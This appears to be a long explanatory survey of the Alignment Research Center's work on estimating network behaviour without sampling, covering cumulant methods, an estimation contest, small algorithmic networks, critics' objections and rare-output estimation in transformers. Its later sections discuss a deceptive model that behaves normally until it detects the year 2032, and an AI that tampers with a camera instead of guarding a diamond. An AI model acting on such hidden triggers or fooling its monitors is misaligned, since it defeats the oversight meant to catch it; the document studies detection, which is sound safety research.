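At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and the advantage held for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling. The theorem implies that it would outperform sampling again in a wider network, but the experiments didn't test widths above 256.

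The algorithms performed poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse. Results for the GELU and tanh activation functions were similar to those for ReLU. Wu and colleagues also compared their algorithms with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in the shallower networks.

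The algorithms' large advantage over sampling is in the number of operations, and they do less well on running time. They were still faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but often slower on deeper ones. Much of their running time goes on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had coded inefficiently. The published counts also leave out redundant operations that the current code performs but better code could avoid. Neither problem looks fundamental.

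### Rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the kind of estimate ARC wants for safety. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if a neuron's sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of crossing the threshold. The networks had 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, counting the one with the threshold. The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

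Sampling becomes unreliable when the probability p of crossing the threshold is below one over the number of samples N. Suppose p is a hundred times lower than 1/N. In about 99% of tests, no sample crosses the threshold and the estimate is zero. In the other 1%, one sample crosses and the estimate is a hundred times too high. The root-mean-square error is about ten times p, so always guessing zero would be more accurate.

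For events 100 times less likely than 1/N, or about two in a million, the third-order algorithm had a relative error under 30%. It remained more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Third-order cumulants are decisive because they capture skew, and a slight skew affects the tail of a distribution far more than its center. To a first approximation, a skewness of 0.1 makes a nearly Gaussian number about 12% more likely to land more than two standard deviations above its mean, and three times as likely to land more than five above. In the experiment, estimates that used only the mean and variance did worse, even when they came from samples. The fourth and higher orders also matter more as the threshold moves further out, but the algorithm drops almost all of them.

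In this setting, the method extends the range of measurable probabilities by a factor of 100 to 10,000. That is a big improvement on sampling, but still far from a failure rate of 10⁻³⁰. Also, the rare event in these networks happens when many small random contributions add up to push a neuron over the threshold, not when a hidden mechanism triggers it.

### Training with the estimates

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a developer can use gradient descent to lower them. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on a small distillation task, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both networks had four hidden layers, with 16 neurons per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

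If A is an output of the teacher and B is the matching output of the student, the average of (A − B)² equals

(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The researchers treated the two networks as one larger network, with no connections between the halves, and gave both halves the same input. They then used covariance propagation through the combined network to compute every term in the formula. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, using 36 random inputs at each step so that the two methods required similar amounts of computation.

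Both students learned over 256 steps, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. This may be because the student's weights stop being random as it learns, so the calculated loss is no longer guaranteed to be accurate. Another possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while errors in the calculated loss can push the student in the same direction each time.

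ARC calls this mechanistic training. As in the last step of Winer's plan, a calculated loss could account for a disaster that never occurred in training. The distillation experiment shows that the gradients work on a tiny problem without rare events, but it doesn't test whether a model trained this way would be safer.

### A contest with deeper networks

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average activations within a fixed budget of operations. AIcrowd, the contest platform, allows any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

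The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and the total prize money to more than $150,000. The compute budget in this phase allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

Sampling did better in these deep networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, surveys the entries whose creators had published their methods. The survey's first version includes one contestant's measurements of ARC's third-order algorithm. The algorithm's improvement shrank from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to a factor of 1.3 at a depth of 32, where the algorithm also became unstable.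 The fourth-order algorithm ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Many of the strong published entries exploited the structure of the network but still ran it on inputs. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every number in the input doubles every number in the output, so an entrant can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, spaced very evenly around a 256-dimensional sphere. In one team's comparison, ordinary random sampling had more than twice the error of nearly the same set of directions. Another contestant proved that, for an idealized infinitely wide network, no fixed set of that many directions with nonnegative weights could do more than about 0.02% better.

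Other entries saved computation by finding the neurons that are almost always inactive, which they could skip, and those that are almost always active, which pass on their sums unchanged. They then used most of their computation on the neurons in between.

Purely analytic methods also improved. One team added a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants to ARC's third-order algorithm, with coefficients fitted on 160 networks. jamesrahenry reports that this reduced its error at layer 32 by 77%. The new method also had a lower error than the full fourth-order version, with roughly 1/200th of the computation. Its error was still about eight times that of the best arrangement of sampled directions.

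The same team got a better score by combining the approaches. It calculated the average activations at layer 9, where the analytic method is still accurate, and compared them with the averages from its samples. The team used the difference, a measure of how unrepresentative the samples were, to correct the final estimate. The correction reduced the error by about 18% on average and improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks.

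The survey covers only part of the field, since many high-scoring entrants published nothing. The organizers removed the two entries with the lowest scores, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. A contest lasting a few weeks can't establish the best possible algorithm, but it shows that ARC's advantage over sampling does not yet extend to deep networks of ordinary width, even when the weights are completely random.

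For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured formula for the error is right, the bound on the third-order algorithm's relative error falls by a factor of about 500. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weights a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. On 100 public test networks, it scored about 25% better than its baseline while using less than a tenth of the allowed computation. The phase closed on October 17.

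### A stronger conjecture fails

While the contest was running, ARC also tried to prove that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, if only slightly. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the attempt had failed.

The conjecture concerned the running total of an estimator's squared errors as the computing budget grows. The expected squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the total for sampling grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. An estimator with a finite total has to improve slightly faster than sampling, by a logarithmic factor. ARC found mechanistic estimators with finite totals for several problems. For one of these, estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula, it reused methods from *Mechanistic estimation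 for expectations of random products*.

Just before ARC released this work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a close relative of the general conjecture, one about a simplified model of computation. ARC verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean. It makes the general conjecture very likely false, but does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle.

ARC had wanted the stronger conjecture because the word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. If every problem had an estimator with a finite total, researchers could have given AI systems the purely formal goal of finding one and hoped that the results would be mechanistic. This substitute was already known to be imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have finite totals too but still work by running samples. Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only a small setback for ARC's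 agenda, but they call it a strategic mistake to have spent about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems would predictably have had a good chance of solving soon.

### Trained weights and real inputs

Even a perfect algorithm for random networks would not work on a trained one. The method depends on each neuron's sum being nearly Gaussian, which is true when the weights are random and the contributions are nearly unrelated. Training can make many neurons respond to the same thing, so that their contributions are related and the sum may not be nearly Gaussian.

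Suppose a trained neuron's sum is 10 when a particular trigger appears in the input, which happens once in 10,000 inputs, and 0 otherwise. The sum has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed 5 with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, because 5 is about 50 standard deviations away. The true probability is one in 10,000. A method that carried forward only means and covariances would therefore miss this behavior, which is the kind a safety researcher would want to find.

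Tracking every higher-order cumulant would take far too much computation, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones matter in a particular network. ARC compares its plan for updating this advice during training to a proof by induction. The result for random networks is part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The rule for updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

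The Alignment Research Center doubts that its idea of treating trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution will work exactly as stated. A network could scramble its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and then use the result. In that case, a short description of the weights might not help, and the estimator might need a short description of the scrambled result.

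The algorithm starts from an input distribution with a simple formula, so real inputs are a separate problem. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as a key challenge for future work. A partial solution exists for small images. In 2022, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues summarized pictures of handwritten digits by the means and covariances of each class, then trained small networks on those summaries.

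## Explaining small trained networks

Training can make an estimate wrong by changing how neurons relate to each other, even if each neuron is active as often as before. Take two neurons that are each active on one input in ten, and a third that is active only when both of them are. In a wide network with random weights, the first two are nearly independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a good estimate of 1% for the third. Suppose the task is to recognize questions, and training adjusts both neurons until they respond to question marks. Each is still active on one input in ten, but when one is active, the other is active 90% of the time. The third is then active on 9% of inputs instead of the estimated 1%.

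An estimator that tracks covariances would catch this, but training can also produce connections that covariances don't show. Suppose neurons A and B are independent and each is active half the time, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator with no other information would put the chance that all three are active together at 1/8, but this never happens. ARC's algorithm for random networks drops most connections of this kind, so it would need advice to keep this one.

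ARC recognized early that its plan might fail at finding this advice. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three challenges: defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a particular output occurs because of a given explanation. ARC had some intuition for why defining and checking explanations should be possible, but no simple account of why finding them should be.

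### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, ARC released a set of trained networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes four families of networks, each trained on a different simple algorithmic task, with 8 to 1,408 parameters per network. Because the inputs follow an exact formula, a network's accuracy is a mathematical fact that can be explained without any knowledge of the world.

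ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 1, 5, 2, the correct answer is the first position. These are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one item at a time. The network keeps a short list of numbers, h, which starts at zero. For each new input x, it computes

h_new = ReLU(W h_old + v x),

where W and v are weights that stay the same at every step. After the last input, another table of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

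| Length of sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate |

### The ten-parameter network

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights that solve this task perfectly, and they are a useful guide to what the trained network does. One hidden neuron adds each new input and the other subtracts it. At the second step, each neuron also subtracts its own old value and adds the other neuron's old value.

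Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the first step, the neurons hold 3 and 0, because ReLU replaces −3 with zero. At the second step, one neuron computes 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. The other computes −5 + 3 − 0 = −2, which becomes 0. The first position scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the second scores 0 − 2 = −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the 3.

The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but slightly different sizes. Call the inputs x and y, and let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. D should be negative whenever y is larger. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the plane of possible pairs (x, y) divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

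D = ax − by

for some positive constants a and b. ARC's explanation goes through the wedges one at a time. In four of them, knowing which constant is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. For example, if both inputs are positive, y is larger and b is larger than a, then by must be larger than ax and D is negative.

The other two wedges contain the line x = y, where the correct answer changes. In these wedges, the network's answer changes along the line ax = by, where a and b are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The two lines are therefore very close, and the network makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between them. Because x and y are independent Gaussians, the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

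This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

ARC also used surprise accounting to judge whether the explanation was complete. A fact with a 50% chance of being true by luck adds one bit of surprise, and a fact with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11. The signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them add 14 bits. Comparing a and b in four wedges adds 4 more, and their near-equality in the other two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a and b almost equal in those two wedges to reach such high accuracy.

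### Where the explanations run out

Checking every region separately soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights that let them handle several regions together. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. An estimate for one network could be close by chance, so they made many variants by adding noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over them. They also used what they had learned to build a network by hand that gets 99.99% of answers right, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

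The 432-parameter network has far too many regions for this approach, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognizable functions and found five. The table gives the approximate value of each and what it would be after the inputs 3, 1, 5, 2.

| Neuron | Approximate value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest input before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest input exceeds that maximum, if it does | 0 |
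| 7 | Largest input so far, minus the latest | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 6 | Largest input apart from the second-latest, minus the latest | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | Largest input apart from the third-latest, minus the latest | 5 − 2 = 3 |

(If all the relevant inputs are negative, the maximum counts as zero.)

These values are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, in which case it falls to the second-largest. In the example, neurons 7 and 6 differ by 2 because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3. ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

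But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and most of the 11 unexplained ones are densely connected to the others. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own design. The descriptions in the table are also only approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. ARC ended up with a plausible account of part of the network but no good way to calculate the 95.3%.

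Outsiders took up the problem after the release. One found that the activations of four neurons closely fit a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network's hidden numbers follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. Someone then asked whether this account could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The second analyst replied that once you know which neurons are active at each step, you can ignore the ReLUs, and the remaining steps can be combined into a single matrix multiplication. This was progress, but it required a different matrix for every pair of positions that the two largest numbers could occupy.

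ARC would regard matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major research breakthrough, even though a language model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as the 432-parameter network. People found the existing explanations, but ARC ultimately wants an algorithm that can find them. ARC also lacked the starting point for RNNs that it has for MLPs. In November 2025, it expected even random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure much more likely to arise by chance.

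### Judging an explanation by its estimate

The account of the five neurons is easy to read, and many interpretability researchers would consider it a good start on an explanation. ARC agrees that it provides some understanding, but judges an explanation by the estimate it produces. Without looking at the weights, someone could estimate the network's accuracy at 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. A good explanation has to raise that estimate to about 95.3% by reasoning about the weights.

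ARC uses this standard partly because a description can be right about the neurons it covers and still leave out whatever causes the failures. It can also be hard to tell which of two descriptions is better, but anyone can compare the errors of two estimates that use the same amount of computation. A numerical score lets an algorithm search for explanations that no person could follow. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability.'"

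Most interpretability research aims at human understanding, and by that measure the field has gone far beyond networks with 32 parameters. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a belief based partly on a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%.

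The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of understanding. Knowing that a neuron responds to cat faces isn't enough to predict how often the network will mistake a fox for a cat. That also depends on how strongly the neuron responds to foxes, what the other neurons do, and how later layers combine their outputs. If Cammarata is right, ARC's search may be easier than it looks, since a network with cleanly separated parts might need simpler advice.

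*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less interested in complete explanations and moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. ARC released its small networks following this debate. It thinks researchers with ambitious goals have spent too much effort partially understanding very complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which is meant to be strong enough to train against, is quite similar to ARC's agenda, but he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work.

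### Watching structure form

The researchers who studied these small networks began with the finished weights. Winer's plan would start earlier, while the weights are still random and the estimator needs no advice, and record structure as training adds it. In his June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center, he treats a network's behavior being many standard deviations from the estimate for random networks as a sign of structure that someone should be able to explain.

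The monitoring algorithm would have the full record of training, including the initial random weights, the examples and every change to the weights. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the algorithm could update the advice after each step of gradient descent. For neurons A, B and C, the advice to the estimator might be to track all three together from the step at which training linked them.

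Winer suspects that watching training and compressing the weights may be closely related. A record of how training built the network also describes a process that could produce it. But he says ARC doesn't fully understand this connection.

ARC has tried a version of the plan on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the weights into that layer stay random and training changes only the output weights. Tracking low-order cumulants doesn't work here, because some choices of output weights make higher-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before a final activation function, as a sum of Hermite polynomials. With a single input x and only two terms, the sum would be

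f(x) = ax + b(x² − 1).

The advice would consist of the numbers a and b. If x is a standard Gaussian, f has mean 0, variance a² + 2b² and third cumulant 6a²b + 8b³. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the variance is 1.5 and the third cumulant is 4. The estimator can calculate these three values without running the network and then use them to estimate the average output after the final activation function.

With more inputs, the advice becomes a set of tables. For n inputs, the table for terms of degree d has nᵈ entries, so with ten inputs the sixth-degree table has a million entries. The advice can be as long as the list of trained weights, so a table of this size is allowed if the hidden layer has at least about a million neurons. ARC believes that an algorithm could learn the tables while gradient descent trains the network.

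Using the tables is harder, because each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over ways of multiplying the tables together. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time available. For less extreme widths, ARC was still looking for a faster method in November 2025, and it warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would run more slowly than sampling. None of the later posts listed on ARC's blog, up to Winer's in June 2026, announces a finished version.

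### A related measure from singular learning theory

Researchers also use singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, to look for a sign of what a network has learned. The theory describes how much room there is to change a network's weights without raising the loss much.

In a model with two weights, p and q, each between −1 and 1, only about 0.008% of the possible weight pairs have a loss below 0.0001 if the loss is p² + q². If the loss is (pq)², about 5.6% do, because either weight can take any value when the other is close enough to zero. Expressed in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction), these are about 14 and 4. As the loss limit ε shrinks, the fraction of weight pairs below it shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second. Researchers can estimate a local version of λ at different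 points in training and look for changes that suggest the network has acquired new structure.

The theory connects to ARC's interest in compression because a smaller λ means that fewer bits are needed to specify weights that work well. It could also help show when structure appears. But λ is a single number and doesn't identify which neurons training has linked, so ARC would still need to extract the advice for its estimator. Researchers also usually estimate λ by measuring the loss on data at many nearby settings of the weights.

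### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends his criticisms to readers.

Matolcsi doubts that every surprising fact has a reasonably simple explanation, even in mathematics. His example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation.

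Matolcsi's biggest worry concerns facts that a network learns from data. An explanation has to take some of these as given, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack." But it would be useless for safety if it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. He could not see how ARC would decide which facts to allow.

He also worried that the search would focus on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might work out Newton's theory, which the model never used, and run out of time before reaching the part of the model responsible for deception. One that avoids them might treat the model's good behavior as a basic fact.

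In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that its position had become much clearer. In 2025, ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explaining them, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, a mechanistic estimator should be able to predict how much losing its queen lowers a program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than one could by having the programs play many games. Only facts about an unknown input distribution would have to come from data, and ARC would prefer the simplest set of facts that accounts for the model's performance. A model needs only a few parameters to store the link between "Barack" and "Obama," while a rule that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

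ARC has also changed its answer to the problem of limited effort. The advice should now describe the structure of the whole network rather than explain one chosen behavior. It should have roughly as many parameters as the network, and the estimator can work out unstructured details when a question requires them. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

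This is a better answer to the problem of Newton's theory, because ARC no longer has to decide in advance which of a model's behaviors deserve an explanation. But it makes the search more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges. ARC would have to explain everything a trillion-parameter network has learned, and it can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. ARC also still has to choose which facts to learn from the data. It proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, on the theory that this will include everything the model could have learned about its environment.

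Another ARC researcher first argued that a framework for explaining networks would be valuable even if it couldn't handle facts learned from data. After more thought and talking to others, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid this problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still thought the problem would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working method for purely mathematical cases.

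Matolcsi raises a similar difficulty about models that use tools or rely on other agents. Explaining why a model solves a problem with a Python interpreter requires knowing that the interpreter works. ARC replies that an explanation can include learned facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns correct answers. Other agents are harder to account for. People can sensibly predict that a store will have food on its shelves because its employees are competent and want to stock them. But if the only reason given for why an AI will protect a diamond is that this is its goal, the explanation can't be used to tell an AI that guards the diamond from one that tampers with the camera. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to guard the diamond. ARC accepts that its methods would not guarantee the alignment of an AI's successors, though the AI could use the same methods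 when building them.

Another objection to watching training is practical. Most of the computation may go into an initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a company could keep using the result for years. If ARC perfected its method after that stage, it would have missed the period when most of the structure formed. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the method, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

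He was more positive about the work on small algorithmic tasks, though he feared that it avoided the questions that worried him most. He wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that explained several networks performing different tasks, and that such a method would give him hope for more realistic models. ARC could try this on the four families of networks in its collection, but the two explanations it has worked through in detail are both for the same task.

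## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posted the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, in 2024 and published it in 2025. They tried to estimate how often a transformer produces a particular output that is too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. Researchers can attempt this without explaining the whole model. ARC writes in *Low probability estimation in language models* that it hopes such estimates could help prevent the worst behavior of AI systems, including deception.

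### Rare events with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each model scores all 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. This choice involves no chance, so the probability of an output depends only on how often the model receives inputs that lead to it.

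The inputs came from eight artificial distributions that pick each token independently of the others. One of them generates strings of hexadecimal digits. These distributions are very unlike text written by people, but they let researchers calculate the exact probability of any given input.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted the outputs. They randomly chose 256 target tokens from those with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These outputs are harmless, but because they are rare and their true rates are known, Wu and Hilton could use them to check estimates made with far less computation.

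They scored the estimates with a measure called the Itakura–Saito loss, which treats an error by a factor of ten the same way at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting each method's estimates with a simple formula before scoring them. They fitted the formula using the true probabilities of other targets.

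### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely than usual to trigger the output, then corrects for having done so. Suppose an input has eight tokens, each token is an X with probability 1/10, and the model produces the target only when all eight are X. The true probability is 10⁻⁸, so 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss it. A tester could instead do the following:

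1. Draw each token as an X with probability 1/2. All eight are then X about once in 256 inputs, so 10,000 runs produce about 39 hits.
2. Calculate how much more common a hit has become. Each X is five times as common as it should be, so eight of them together are 5⁸, or 390,625, times as common.
3. Count each hit as 1/390,625 of a hit.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs. This gives 39 ÷ 390,625 ÷ 10,000, or about 10⁻⁸.

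The tester in this example already knows the trigger, but Wu and Hilton had to work out which inputs to favor. They used gradients, which show how changing the input would affect the target's score. One method estimates which tokens raise the score at each position and draws those tokens more often. The other starts from a random input and changes one token at a time, favoring changes that raise the score.

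### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation measures how close the model comes to producing the output on ordinary inputs, perhaps none of which trigger it. The simplest version uses the margin, which is the target's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model outputs the target when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin averages −10 in a sample, with a standard deviation of 2. If it follows a bell curve, zero is five standard deviations above the average, and the probability of exceeding it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Small errors can change this estimate a lot. With a standard deviation of 2.5, zero would be only four standard deviations above the average, and the probability would be about 100 times higher.

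A more sophisticated version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), relies on the presumption of independence. It works with the activations just before the model computes its final scores:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record these activations.
2. Transform the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Split each activation into two parts, one along the direction that favors the target and one containing everything else.
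4. Combine the first part from every input with the second part from every input, which gives n² artificial activations.
5. Calculate the fraction of these that would make the model output the target.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 inputs push the model strongly toward the target, and 50 others leave the competing tokens weak enough for such a push to succeed. No input does both, so counting gives an estimate of zero. Pairing the push from each input with the competing tokens from every input gives 100 million combinations. Of these, 20 × 50 = 1,000 meet both conditions, so the estimate becomes 10⁻⁵. This will be too low if the two conditions tend to occur together, and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

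Both families of methods did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling beat activation extrapolation. This was disappointing for ARC, whose theory favors activation extrapolation. QLD can give a probability for an event that nobody has observed, because it combines separate facts about the model, whereas importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. But even QLD is only loosely related to a mechanistic estimate, since it starts from activations on sampled inputs instead of deducing them from the weights. Matolcsi, who was at ARC when the paper came out, liked the experiments but called them a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise concedes that the group's approach had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

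### Triggers that a search may never find

Importance sampling can be badly wrong without any sign. In the eight-token example, suppose another token, Y, has a probability of 1/5, and that eight Ys also trigger the output. The true probability is then about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who draws an X half the time must draw the other tokens less often. If their probabilities all shrink in proportion, Y appears one time in nine, and eight Ys appear about once in 43 million inputs. The tester's 10,000 runs would almost certainly include none, and the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁸, more than 250 times too low. The method is still right on average, but only because the rare tester who drew eight Ys would get an estimate of about 1%.

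Gradients help when inputs that resemble a trigger already raise the target's score, which might not happen in a model that was hiding its behavior. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing evidence of that date might almost never appear in tests but would be everywhere in 2032. Hilton argues that methods that look inside the model are more promising here than methods that only observe its outputs.

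A deductive estimate can combine the probabilities of separate conditions, so it would not need to find an input that triggers the rare output. In ARC's example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic if it is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. If an analysis of the model finds the internal feature behind each of the 20, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, treating them as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the analysis also showed that evidence that the year is 2032 activates all 20 features, the estimate would rise to at least the probability of seeing that evidence.

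ARC also argues that a rough estimate may be enough to expose a deceptive model. Such a model has to determine whether it is in training, and will occasionally be wrong. A catastrophic action is too complicated for an honest model to take by accident, so even a small chance of a deceptive model taking one deliberately could make its estimated risk much higher than an honest model's.

But finding the right features is difficult. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of features and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Because researchers train it to reproduce typical activations, it might never learn a feature that represents lethality, which could be very informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for typical inputs. ARC lists how to choose a better training objective as a major open question.

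### The same benchmark with different scoring

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) uses the same transformers and input distributions. Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment Wu and Hilton made before scoring, because it requires true probabilities that nobody would have outside a benchmark. Their loss stays finite when an estimate is zero, and users can choose how heavily it penalizes underestimates compared with overestimates.

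Importance sampling no longer performed best. For the rarest targets, it often found no input that triggered them and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. One likely reason is that its transformation makes an activation's components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the model's activations and draws samples from it. It then keeps the samples with the highest margins, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some margins are above zero. If a tenth of the samples pass each of seven stages, the event's estimated probability is 10⁻⁷. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model.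 When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because most of its errors are overestimates.

The new results make importance sampling look weaker, but they are not a success for mechanistic estimation, because the staged method still relies on sampling. It samples activations instead of inputs, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is also noisy for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%.

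### Forecasts for larger models

Researchers outside ARC have estimated the probability of rare behavior in much larger models, mostly with improved sampling methods. In February 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* described the field as "still in its infancy".

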